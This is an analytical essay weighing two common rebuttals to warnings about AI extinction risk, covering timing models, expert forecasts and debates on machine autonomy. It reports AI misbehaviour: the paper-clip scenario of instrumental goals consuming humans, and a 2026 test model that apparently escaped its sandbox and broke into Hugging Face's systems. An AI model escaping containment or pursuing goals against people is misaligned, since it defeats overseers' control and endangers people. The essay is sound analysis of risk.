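# "It Is Decades Away" and "We Would Never Give Machines Autonomy": Two Rebuttals to Warnings About AI, Examined

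## The two rebuttals and who has made them

Some researchers and philosophers warn that artificial intelligence (AI) poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. They are concerned about superintelligence, which is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in almost every field of thought. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described one way it could arise, in which machines able to improve their own design would do so repeatedly, each version better at the job than the last, until human ability fell far behind. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the warning in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *AI Dangers* (Dubhashi and Lappin, 2017) retells his best-known example, in which a machine without malice, whose only goal is to make paper clips, might adopt instrumental goals (aims that help to achieve another aim),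 such as using up every resource within reach, human beings included. In 2023 the heads of the three leading AI laboratories signed a one-sentence statement, which *AI 14 a very good sentence* reproduces in full and which begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". By autumn 2026, according to Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years above 10 per cent, and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton thought that figure "not unreasonable".

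Two of the many replies to this warning have circulated since at least 2014, mostly in magazines and interviews. One is that superintelligence is decades away, and the other is that nobody would be foolish enough to give machines autonomy. Each combines a factual claim with the inference that the warning can be dismissed, and the inference can be wrong even if the claim is true.

### The timescale rebuttal

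Written out, the argument from distance runs as follows.

1. Superintelligence is decades away, and perhaps centuries.
2. If it is that far away, nobody can usefully work on its dangers now, or nobody needs to.
3. So attention to those dangers now is wasted.

The opening line is a forecast. The line after it is a practical inference, and no fact about computers settles it.

Andrew Ng is the most quoted advocate. He taught AI at Stanford, built AI systems at Google and then became chief scientist of the Chinese web company Baidu. In a February 2015 interview for Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he saw no "realistic path" from AI work at the time to the outcome that Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking feared. He gave the whole argument a few months later in another interview, which the blog Ciencia en Canoa (2015) reposted. He allowed that a computer might turn evil hundreds of years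 from now, if people invented some technology that nobody had yet heard of. He did not worry about this for the same reason he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. Nobody had set foot on the planet, so "how can we productively worry about this problem now?"

Ng applied the Mars comparison to different kinds of machine. He applied it to "killer robots" at a conference that Fortune (2016) covered, and to "evil superintelligence" in a written answer that HuffPost carried as *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*. By March 2017, when Stanford's business school reported his views (Stanford GSB, 2017), he was talking about sentient machines, which he thought might take hundreds or thousands of years. The warning requires neither sentience nor evil, and the journalist Jesse Singal also makes this point about malice in *How To Navigate The Increasingly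 Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*. So a forecast that conscious or evil machines are far off does not show that superintelligence is too. Ng was also less dismissive of other people's work on the problem than the comparison suggests. He told the 2016 conference that he did not object to committees studying it, though he did not want to sit on one.

Dubhashi and Lappin, two academics in Gothenburg, made the more careful case, arguing against the idea that growing computer power would carry AI to superintelligence. Moore's Law describes exponential growth in the power of chips, they argued, whereas AI had advanced in irregular and often unforeseen spurts. Its recent successes had come on narrow tasks such as recognising images, nearly all of which had large amounts of training data. They therefore judged the probability of superintelligence "exceedingly small, at least within the foreseeable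 future", and added that most leading researchers agreed. Surveys can check that last claim, and Oren Etzioni, discussed under the next rebuttal, ran one in 2016.

They also gave a separate argument for the practical inference, which Ng had not done. To respond sensibly to a threat, they argued, people need a good estimate of the risk and a good understanding of the technology or natural process behind it. They held that climate change and gene editing met both conditions but superintelligence met neither, so any response to it would be guesswork. This is the best version of the timescale rebuttal, but if progress comes in spurts that nobody foresees, a confident forecast that superintelligence is far off is hard to defend too.

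Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, seems to have held a weaker position than Ng's. A commenter in the online thread *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* (the letters stand for "unfriendly AI") summarised remarks LeCun made in a video. According to the summary, human-level AI, which can do most intellectual work as well as people can, was not near, and people should discuss the important issues it would raise but not act on them until it was. This account is second-hand, but the position is a common one. Ng asked whether anybody can work on the problem productively, which a single piece of useful early work would answer. Whether LeCun is right that nobody needs to act yet depends on preparation time, the time needed to develop and put in place adequate safeguards. If a danger is forty years off and preparation takes thirty, there are ten years to spare, but if preparation takes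 fifty, work should already have begun. For this reason, the computer scientist Stuart Russell has directed his reply at the inference that nobody needs to act yet, rather than at the forecast that human-level AI is not near.

### The autonomy rebuttal

The other reply needs no date.

1. An AI system, however capable, can threaten humanity only if it has autonomy or can replicate itself.
2. No developer will give a machine either of these.
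3. So AI, however capable, will not threaten humanity.

This rebuttal combines a conditional claim with a prediction about what people will do. Self-replication, in which a program makes and runs working copies of itself without human help, is considered alongside autonomy because much of the reassurance in this rebuttal depends on people being able to switch a machine off. In 2018 the psychologist Steven Pinker recalled how the astronaut Dave, in the film *2001*, disables the computer HAL with a screwdriver. The screwdriver works because there is only one HAL and Dave can reach it.

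Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, published the core of the reply in December 2014. *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the University of Washington's computer science department, preserves the main points of his article. Etzioni wrote that the dystopian view is wrong because "it equates intelligence with autonomy". He compared expecting an AI to act for its own purposes to expecting a calculator to start making its own calculations. He attributed the confusion to people's fear of becoming irrelevant.

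Pinker made the same separation in his book *Enlightenment Now*, from which he adapted *We're told to fear robots* (2018) for Popular Science. Intelligence, he argued, is the ability to find new means to a goal, and the goal comes from somewhere else. Humans have both because natural selection, a competitive process, produced both. A designed system need not combine them, and he compared fearing that it will to fearing that jets, having outflown eagles, will one day swoop down and seize our cattle. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and LeCun built a whole Scientific American article, *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), on this point. They argued that AI systems never went through natural selection, so they never needed a survival instinct, and without one they have no drive to dominate. They gave the example of female Asian elephants, which are highly intelligent and live in cooperative groups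 without clear dominance hierarchies. The comparison shows that intelligence can exist without a wish to rule. But the paper-clip machine has no such wish either, and people who warn about it are describing an instrumental goal, which needs no instinct.

Of these writers, Pinker came closest to predicting outright that nobody would give machines autonomy. He wrote that one can imagine a malevolent computer that is all-powerful, always on and tamper-proof, and that the way to deal with it is simple: "Don't build one." He thought the paper-clip story refuted itself because it required engineers brilliant enough to design an omnipotent machine and stupid enough to "give it control of the universe without testing how it works".

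An unstated assumption connects the conditional and the prediction, namely that autonomy does not come with intelligence, so a machine will have it only if somebody builds it in. Etzioni's calculator and Zador and LeCun's missing instinct are both arguments for this assumption. The rebuttal needs it because developers' restraint cannot protect anyone from autonomy that arises without their adding it. Russell's reply to the rebuttal attacks this assumption.

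### Two meanings of "autonomy"

Suppose a traveller asks a booking assistant for a flight to Lisbon and three nights in a hotel for under €900. The assistant searches, compares prices, finds another fare when the first sells out, fills in the forms and pays. It is an agent, an AI system that uses tools such as a browser or a command line to carry out tasks rather than only answering questions. It has operational autonomy because it acts over many steps without a person approving each one. But the traveller chose the trip, so the assistant lacks goal autonomy, which would mean pursuing aims that no person assigned, such as booking a trip to Oslo because some process inside the program had produced that goal. A more cautious product that listed three itineraries and left the traveller to book one would be tool AI, which only supplies answers or plans that people then decide whether to act on.

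Proponents of the rebuttal use "autonomy" to mean both goal autonomy and operational autonomy. In 2014 Etzioni plainly meant goal autonomy. In 2017 he and his father, the sociologist Amitai Etzioni, used both senses in a single Issues in Science and Technology article, *Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?* They answered the fear of takeover by writing that smart machines "have no goals or motivations of their own", and that driverless cars had no reason to unite and march on Washington. A few paragraphs later they graded weapons by operational autonomy. In their account, Israel's Iron Dome needs a human to command each choice of target, while a South Korean sentry robot on the border with the North can select targets and fire, though a person can override it. Fully autonomous weapons would need no human input at all. The Etzionis thought the prospect of such weapons real enough that,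 instead of predicting that nobody would build them, they called a pause sensible and suggested that nations explore a ban.

The Etzionis also observed in their article that driverless cars learn from experience, and might notice other cars breaking the speed limit and "decide to speed as well". They proposed a second layer of AI programs, "AI Guardians", to catch such behaviour, but conceded that they knew of no way to build a perfect system. A car that learned to speed from the traffic would have no ambitions, but it would have acquired a behaviour that no person assigned to it. That is hard to reconcile with the article's earlier, confident claim about machines and motives.

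Pinker's 2018 text also uses both senses of autonomy. He means goals when he separates thinking from wanting, and permission to act, the operational sense, when he doubts that anyone would hand control to an untested system. Jerry Kaplan, who teaches a Stanford course on the social and economic impact of AI, is clearer about what he denies. In *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, written for Persuasion in July 2026, he granted that AI systems might improve themselves autonomously, which he called "entirely feasible", but rejected the idea that they would form goals of their own. He thought a superintelligent AI would sit and wait for input. As support, he cited that week's news that a model OpenAI was testing had escaped its test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an online library of AI models. Kaplan pointed out that the model then finished its assigned task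 and reported its results. This is fair evidence against the idea that machines will form their own goals, but a much weaker answer to Bostrom's example, because the paper-clip machine is also just finishing its assigned task.

The rebuttal is valid only if "autonomy" means the same thing in both premises. In the operational sense, the conditional is fairly plausible, because an AI that needs a person's approval for every step has few ways to do harm by itself, although it could still give bad advice or help someone with bad intentions. But the prediction then becomes an ordinary claim about what companies and customers do, which anyone can check. If "autonomy" means goal autonomy, the prediction looks safer, since hardly any customer wants an assistant with projects of its own. But the conditional becomes less plausible, because a machine that pursues an assigned goal too well would be dangerous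 even though it has no goal autonomy. A reader who agrees that nobody would give machines their own goals, and then concludes that machines will not act unsupervised, has switched from one meaning to the other.

Some sceptics reject the takeover story without assuming, as most earlier critics did, that AI must be autonomous to be dangerous. In *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, published in Breakthrough Journal in November 2026, two writers see little evidence that AI agents act of their own volition, but argue that software "need not be autonomous, much less self aware, to do terrible damage". Such damage falls short of extinction, and they dismiss doomsday estimates.

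### How the wording has changed

In 2015 Ng spoke of "hundreds of years", but few of the critics writing in 2026 give a number when they express doubts about speed. In September the computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, stated that Anthropic and OpenAI "are not able to create superintelligent AI". His claim is about two companies and the kind of AI they build, and it is compatible with success elsewhere or by other means. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) distinguishes two claims in the present warnings, one about where AI is going and one about how fast and how far it will go. The timescale rebuttal needs to dispute only the speed.

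Ng has since shifted to a different argument. In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a letter from his newsletter that a blog on higher education reposted in December 2025, he describes takeover scenarios as resting "less on science than science fiction" and says they are spread by large companies that want regulation to burden their competitors and by founders who hope to excite investors. Such motives may well exist, but they have no bearing on when superintelligence will arrive.

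Pinker has conceded more than the others. In September 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander challenged him to a public debate on AI. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), where he still called most of the doom scenarios "preposterous". But according to a summary of the letter relayed by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, he admitted that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and how recklessly companies would release products. According to the same summary, he also listed poorly constrained AI agents among the risks he takes seriously, along with bioterrorism and cyberattacks. In 2018 he had found it absurd that clever engineers would hand over control without testing. By November 2026 he was again criticizing doom scenarios. Pinker (2026), *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, argues against one in which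 a superintelligent AI kills nearly everyone in 2030, and notes that 2027, the year its authors had once thought most likely, was about six weeks away.

### Why one can fail without the other

Several of these writers use both rebuttals at once, so the two are easy to mistake for a single argument. In his 2014 article, Etzioni uses the calculator example and also writes that what comes easily to a child would stay difficult for software "for many years to come". In 2017, the Etzionis denied that machines have motives and also found superintelligence too speculative to justify general controls "at this time". Kaplan sees no persuasive evidence that computers will form their own goals, "much less anytime soon".

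The two rebuttals are logically independent. Someone who expects superintelligence next spring can still believe it will act only on instructions, and someone who expects developers to give machines as much autonomy as they can use can still believe the danger is two centuries away. Rapid progress in AI therefore does not refute Etzioni's calculator argument, and widespread use of unsupervised booking assistants would not bring superintelligence closer.

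Even if both rebuttals failed, that would not prove the warning right, because critics have other arguments. Alexander's reply, *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, quotes Pinker's argument that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Pinker's 2018 article borrows another argument from the computer scientist Ramez Naam, that an AI that designs a better chip in an instant must still wait for someone to build the factory. The Korea Times' October 2026 editorial, *AI's risks are no reason for panic*, uses neither rebuttal. It attributes that year's incidents largely to lapses of oversight and engineering that known security practices can mitigate, and asks for "prudence more than panic".

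## Does a distant arrival date justify waiting?

Suppose Ng was right in 2015 and superintelligence is still decades away. The timescale rebuttal then depends on whether a distant arrival date justifies waiting. Ng's claim that nobody can do anything useful yet is harder to answer than the claim that there will be time later.

### The asteroid and the Mars colony

Russell (2019), in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, imagined that astronomers had found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, fifty years later. He expected that nobody would propose waiting until 2068 to start on a solution, and that a worldwide emergency project would begin at once, because "we can’t say in advance how much time is needed". How late people can safely begin depends on how long preparation takes as well as on the date of impact.

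Russell also rejected Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars. People are already putting enormous scientific and technical resources into making AI more capable, whereas nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars. The comparison appeals partly because this makes overpopulation there seem unlikely ever to happen. He thought a closer comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe, drink or eat there.

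Most of the AI researchers Etzioni polled in 2016 expected superintelligence to take more than 25 years. He called that "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that experts did not see a threat. Dafoe and Russell (2016), in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the poll had not asked about threats. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" and still considered the risk serious. They added that, by Etzioni's logic, people should also ignore climate change. In his published response, Etzioni agreed that claims about AI risk need data but did not address the climate comparison.

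These comparisons show that distance alone doesn't justify waiting. They are a weaker answer to Dubhashi and Lappin's point that superintelligence, unlike climate change, is too poorly understood for a sensible response. Astronomers know what an asteroid is and can calculate its path, but a project to prepare for superintelligence would have to begin by guessing what it will be.

### A worked example

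Someone whose middle estimate for the arrival of dangerous AI is forty years from now may still have to accept a sizeable chance that it arrives within ten. Suppose that dangerous AI has the same chance of arriving each year if it has not already arrived, and an even chance of arriving within forty years. The yearly chance is then about 1.7 per cent, and the chance of arrival within t years is 1 − 2^(−t/40). The chance of arrival within ten years is therefore 16 per cent, or roughly one in six.

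Suppose also that adequate safeguards take fifteen years of work. If people start now, they finish in year 15, and the chance that AI arrives first is 23 per cent. If they start in ten years, they finish in year 25, and the chance is 35 per cent. The delay raises that chance by 12 percentage points, which is a large increase if the danger is extinction.

If early work is mostly misdirected, so that each of the first ten years counts for only a fifth of a year, a decade of effort yields two years' progress. Thirteen years' work then remains, and the safeguards are ready in year 23. Starting now gives a 33 per cent chance that AI arrives first, so most of the gain from starting early disappears.

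| When work starts | Assumption about the work | Safeguards ready | Chance that AI arrives first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | Every year counts in full | Year 15 | 23% |
| Now | Each of the first ten years counts for a fifth | Year 23 | 33% |
| In ten years | Every year counts in full | Year 25 | 35% |
| In ten years | Money saved meanwhile cuts the work to five years | Year 15 | 23% |

The arrival forecast is the same in every row. Two people can agree on it and still disagree about whether to begin, because only one of them thinks early work will carry over. As the last row shows, they may also disagree about whether people who wait can later use what they have saved to buy a much faster programme. If they can, they lose nothing by waiting.

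The economist Robin Hanson would also dispute the constant yearly chance. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he argued that assuming one exaggerates the chance of early arrival unless progress is "lumpy", meaning it comes in a few large jumps. If AI appeared all at once, an average wait of two centuries would mean a half per cent chance next year, which he accepted might be reason enough to act. If progress comes in many small steps, though, AI might take a tenth more or less time than expected, and would hardly ever arrive in a small fraction of that time. In the example, AI would then arrive between year 36 and year 44, and a fifteen-year programme could safely begin in year 20.

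Hanson had evidence that innovation is usually gradual. The speed and energy efficiency of the best locomotives rose fairly smoothly from the nineteenth century on, and in every academic field the most cited papers account for only a small share of all citations. But predicting an arrival date from gradual progress requires knowing how much progress remains. He thought experienced AI researchers could tell they were not close. In the same interview, he advised against believing their usual estimates of forty or fifty years, because their answers change with the wording of the question. He thought the true figure was longer, probably a century or more, but answers that unstable are also a poor basis for ruling out an early date.

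### The case for waiting

Hanson has also made the fullest case that early work is wasted. He asked his interviewers to imagine giving people in the year 1000 the job of dealing with nuclear war, social media addiction and police invasions of privacy. Setting up a research field for this would have been absurd, he argued, because a field is worth building only shortly before somebody needs it. He expected AI to become a large part of the world and to merit a good deal of thought when it did, but he wanted a special reason to start early, since people who wait will know more and have more money.

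He developed the point about knowledge in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022), a post on his blog, Overcoming Bias. People have usually learned to control a technology by seeing in detail how it does particular jobs. If an AI that a taxi firm used for scheduling stopped sending cars to the right places, the firm would soon notice and replace it. He expected most failures to be of this kind. The only exception he took seriously was a sudden jump in which one system overtook everyone else before anybody could respond.

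The asteroid analogy does not answer this objection. Nobody in the year 1000 could have designed a safeguard for a nuclear reactor, even with a perfect forecast of the twentieth century. The argument for waiting depends on how closely the present resembles the year 1000, and it has weakened with time, whatever the date of superintelligence. Hanson's condition was that people should have concrete systems to study. By 2026, AI agents were in everyday use and at least one had broken out of its test environment, so even someone who thinks superintelligence is a century off can study such failures now.

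The computer scientist Michael Littman compared early safety research to designing airbags before anyone had thought of cars. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), a survey of such arguments, replied that researchers had already published a great deal on AI safety. That answer is weak, since published research can still be useless. Its better answer is that AI already operates in the world, so safety work can develop alongside it, as car safety did once there were cars.

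Developments after 2015 partly support Littman. The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt, who favoured early work, did not expect superintelligent systems to have the same architectures as the AI of the day, according to a project summary in Kumar (2016), *AI Researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt*. In 2017, the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky gave as an example of current safety research the problem of getting a reinforcement learner, a program that learns by trial and reward, to identify the right goal. Large language models then became the leading systems. They also undergo training by reward, so the earlier work may still be useful, but a safeguard designed around the details of 2015 programs would probably have needed rebuilding.

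Work that did not depend on those details has lasted better. In *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord recalls meeting Allan Dafoe about ten years earlier, when Dafoe was trying to found a field called AI governance and Ord did not know what he meant by it. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and governments seek their advice. Hanson had said in 2019 that it was too early for field-building to be useful. The field's growth does not prove that it has made anyone safer, but the people Dafoe's generation trained were available when governments wanted advice.

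Another objection is that present harms, such as biased decisions and lost jobs, deserve the attention instead. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports an experiment with 10,800 people on whether warnings of catastrophe reduce public concern about present harms. People who read the warnings remained just as worried about present harms, and participants consistently ranked those harms higher than catastrophic risks. But research time and money are still limited. A researcher who spends a year on superintelligence cannot spend that year on biased loan decisions, and the experiment did not measure how laboratories or governments divide their money.

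Early warnings can also damage the credibility of the people who give them. Hanson feared that if many people raised the alarm long before the problem was urgent, the public would come to treat it as scaremongering and would not listen when it mattered. Ord, who is not a sceptic, expects something similar if the years that people now name pass without incident. This risk is a good reason to avoid naming a year, but a much weaker reason to delay research, which can go on without any public alarm.

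### Weighing early work against late work

Ord (2014) had set out the trade-off systematically twelve years earlier, in *The Timing of Labour Aimed at Reducing Existential Risk*. He began with the main reason for delay, which he called nearsightedness. The further off a threat is, the less clearly anyone can see its form or how best to tackle it. Someone who spends ten years making one kind of AI safer may find that another kind mattered more, or that ordinary researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done now had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. If each early year in the worked example counted for a tenth, the safeguards would be ready in year 24, and starting at once would reduce the chance that AI arrives first only from 35 to 34 per cent.

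He then listed kinds of work that gain from being early:

- Changing course helps more the sooner it happens, because less effort goes in the wrong direction.
- Training, and anything else that lastingly improves people's abilities, pays off over more years.
- Recruiting multiplies later effort. An hour spent on it early might produce a hundred hours of work afterwards.
- Some research has to happen in sequence, as a builder must finish one storey before starting the next, and extra people cannot compress it much.

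Ord was least sure about research that has to be done in sequence, and the last row of the table above depends on it. A crash programme can finish fifteen years' work in five only if most of the work can be done in parallel.

Ord recommended spending the next decade mainly on direction, skills and growth, which he thought could be worth ten times as much as ordinary work, and leaving most of the specific research until afterwards. He partly agreed with people who would wait, but his plan does not support doing nothing. He was writing in 2014, when surveyed experts' median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the most cited researchers. The decade he set aside for groundwork ended in 2024, so under his plan it is now time for the specific research, even if the forecast is no shorter.

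Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, gave a reason for starting some specific research sooner. Nobody knows when AI will arrive, and if it arrives early, few people will have had time to prepare, so each person's work will have mattered more. Only people working now can prepare for an early arrival, while others can prepare for a late one later.

To see how large this effect might be, he compared work aimed at AI that arrives "soon", within twenty years, with work aimed at AI that arrives "later", in the fifty years after that. He assumed that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, each doubling of the total effort adds about the same chance of solving it. An extra year of work is then worth ten times as much on a problem that will receive a hundred years' work in all as on one that will receive a thousand. The comparison comes out as

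v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

S stands for soon and L for later. In each case, v is the value of a little extra work, p is the probability of facing that case, n measures how relevant today's work will turn out to be, and r is the total resources that people will have devoted to the problem by the time they need a solution. The ratio for r is inverted because an extra contribution is worth less when others have done more work.

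The median estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Cotton-Barratt worked, were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. The researchers thought late arrival was more than four times as likely as early arrival, but by their estimates work aimed at early arrival was still about three times as valuable as work aimed at late arrival.

The result reverses in Cotton-Barratt's second model, where work done today attracts more people, who attract more in turn, so that effort on each problem grows exponentially. The value of work aimed at early arrival, relative to work aimed at late arrival, is then the ratio of probabilities, 0.22, multiplied by the ratio of the work already done on the later problem to the work already done on the sooner one, for which the median estimate was 3. That gives 0.66, so work aimed at late arrival is worth about 1.5 times as much. Cotton-Barratt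 built the two models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them.

The estimates were also very uncertain. Five people guessed the ratio of total resources, and their answers ran from 1.4 to 30. In the first model, multiplying everyone's lowest figures gives about 0.1, and multiplying the highest gives about 150. Cotton-Barratt also assumed that AI safety work is valuable, so the result cannot persuade anyone who denies that. But the models do show a mistake in the timescale rebuttal, because even if AI probably will not come soon, preparing for the case in which it does may be among the best uses of an extra year of work.

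A later model, in Cook and Corlouer's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (2022), lets old research gradually lose its relevance. A single funder can spend money now or invest it and spend more later. With an even chance that AGI (artificial general intelligence, or roughly human-level AI) would arrive by 2030 and a hard safety problem, the best plan was to spend about 35 per cent of the fund each year. With an even chance by 2050, it was about 5 or 6 per cent, still more than the 3 per cent at most that Cook and Corlouer believed funders were spending. So in this model a distant date justifies spending more slowly, but never stopping. It also makes the choice of schedule matter less. In the hard 2050 case, the best plan did less than 2 per cent better than steady spending of 4 per cent a year. All these figures depend on Cook and Corlouer's guesses about interest rates, difficulty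 and much else.

### Waiting for a signal

Even if early work is worth little, waiting to begin until AI is close works only if somebody notices that it is close. Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, argued that no agreed signal will ever come.

Yudkowsky started from a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75 per cent of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10 per cent of the time. He thought people held back more from fear of looking foolish than from doubt that there was a fire. An alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door, but everybody hears it, so everybody can leave without embarrassment. He expected AI to produce plenty of warning signs but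 no shared signal of this kind.

One of Yudkowsky's reasons was that a technology feels equally remote to most people whether it is fifty years away or two. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight would take fifty years, and they flew in 1903. Another was that people can always explain a milestone away. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people mainly concluded that chess needs less general intelligence than they had thought. Yudkowsky also described a conference panel of eminent researchers who agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive feat that they were very confident nobody could achieve in the next two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers. Researchers who hesitate to make that prediction are unlikely to warn the world ten years before AGI arrives.

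The prediction has held up fairly well. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* points out that people had at various times proposed chess, Go, the Turing test, art and driving as the sign that AGI was near. AI systems have now managed all of them, and there is still no general agreement that it is. Yudkowsky was less successful with a more specific forecast, that the heads of major AI research groups would still be publishing articles against such fears when AGI was almost complete. Three of those heads instead signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Warnings about AI have become respectable, but people still disagree about when AGI will arrive and what to do about it.

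Hanson expects clearer notice, with concrete problems appearing while there is still time to fix them. Whether that notice would be enough depends on how quickly people can interpret it. The International AI Safety Report 2026, quoted by barnoldlaw (2026), describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which AI systems improve rapidly while evidence about their risks is slow to emerge. One Giant Leap's *The AI evidence dilemma* stresses that acting on too little evidence also has risks. Waiting does bring knowledge, as Hanson says, but perhaps too slowly to keep up with AI development.

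Ord now argues against waiting for the uncertainty to clear, because it probably will not clear until the events are under way, when only the bluntest responses will be left. He compares a government that picks the forecast it likes best to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20 per cent chance of erupting next year and carries on as though it will not. His range for the arrival of AI powerful enough to transform the world is 3 to 100 years, with a median of 2038. He wants governments to prepare for an early date, and he thinks people already working on AI risk may be neglecting projects that need five years or more to produce results.

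Without an alarm, waiting until an unspecified "later" is not a workable plan. Yudkowsky argued that if aliens were due to land in thirty years, anyone who advised doing nothing yet ought to have a schedule showing what should start, and how long before the landing. He had noticed that donors who planned to give to his institute "next year" were often still planning to give "next year" a year later. He suggested that researchers who meant to take up the problem later spend a couple of hours every six months on the best safety scheme they could devise, and publish it even if it was not good enough. The lack of an alarm does not make early research productive, however, and a reader who accepts everything Yudkowsky wrote could still think the research of 2017 was useless.

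## Must autonomy be given for a machine to have it?

Etzioni's calculator argument assumes that a machine has only the autonomy somebody gives it. In 1960 the journal Science carried an early dispute over this assumption between Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), and Arthur Samuel, a computer scientist at IBM.

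### Wiener and Samuel

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) rejected the common belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it, and the inference that its makers can always step in and change its course. His main evidence was a checkers program that rated each possible move by adding up weighted scores for things such as pieces gained and mobility. From time to time it paused to review its past games and adjusted the weights to fit the ones it had won. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat the man who had programmed it. Wiener concluded that such machines "escape from the completely effective control" of their makers.

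Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, replied that September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the passage with cuts. He wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will. Its apparent intentions, he argued, are the programmer's or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer specified. In his view, anyone who thought otherwise had to believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

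Samuel and Wiener disagreed about less than this suggests. Samuel's "subsidiary intentions" are close to what later writers call instrumental goals, and Wiener's argument did not depend on machines having wills. The machines in his examples do what people told them to do. The owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production. A machine that has learned to fight from war games sacrifices national survival to win on points. Samuel's reply is a good answer to the fear that computers will turn evil, but it doesn't address the harm machines can do by following instructions.

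Wiener also argued that people can lose control of a machine simply because it is fast. To stop it, they must find out what it is doing while there is still time to act. He compared a slow operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because he cannot sense the position of his body. Likewise, an operator may have a working off switch but not know when to use it. If so, a machine can gain operational autonomy even though its owners never agreed to give up control.

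In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) denied that AI was a threat and wrote that some problems "should, in all justice, be delegated to machines". He had not changed his mind by *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (Samuel, 1981), which called Wiener's later worries "an almost paranoid obsession" and largely unjustified. Events up to then supported him, but the computers of that time were too limited to test an argument about machines that approach human intelligence. Samuel also recalled that in 1952 Wiener had seen little danger because he expected computers to remain far simpler than brains, an expectation Samuel thought too complacent.

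A machine could come to have autonomy in at least three ways. People could grant it deliberately, companies could gradually give up supervision to keep pace with rivals, or a system could acquire instrumental goals while pursuing an assigned task. The autonomy rebuttal has to rule out all of them.

### Deliberate grants

In 2019 LeCun shared the Scientific American article he had written with Zador, and several researchers argued with him in the comments. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange. LeCun wrote that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine open-ended objectives without safeguards. He thought warning against this was like warning that cars without brakes would kill people, which is true, but nobody would be stupid enough to leave out the brakes.

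By 2026 LeCun had a lower opinion of the engineers. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) asked him about that year's incidents, including the break-in at Hugging Face, and he answered that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". He blamed the sandboxes meant to contain them, which he called "leaky and horribly designed", and said that many AI laboratories do not understand cybersecurity. He was still not worried about extinction, since he considers such failures "totally preventable". But the rebuttal predicts that developers will prevent such failures, and by LeCun's own account these developers failed to prevent them.

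The prediction must also hold for every developer. Suppose fifty organisations can build a dangerous system, and each has a 1 per cent chance in any year of letting it act without adequate safeguards. If their choices are independent, the chance that at least one does so is about 40 per cent in the first year and 92 per cent within five years. In the debate, Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun for work on deep learning, asked how anyone could guarantee that nobody would act stupidly or, more probably, out of greed for power.

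LeCun answered that a second machine, designed only to neutralise the first, would win every time if it had similar computing resources, because specialised machines beat general ones. He compared such machines to a police force with jurisdiction over AI systems but not people. This might work, but a police machine that had to wait for a person to approve each move would be too slow to stop a fast opponent. LeCun's remedy therefore requires someone to give a powerful machine operational autonomy, which, according to the rebuttal, nobody will do.

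The one real case the participants argued over was Facebook. LeCun said that the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and had later stopped using time spent in the app as a measure of success. To him, this proved that people can change a machine's objective when problems appear. To Russell, it proved that competent people had put the wrong objective into a very powerful system, since otherwise Facebook would have had no reason to change it. The case supports both of them. Facebook could correct its mistake because the system did nothing to stop its managers from changing it, and because the damage done in the meantime was not fatal.

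### Competition

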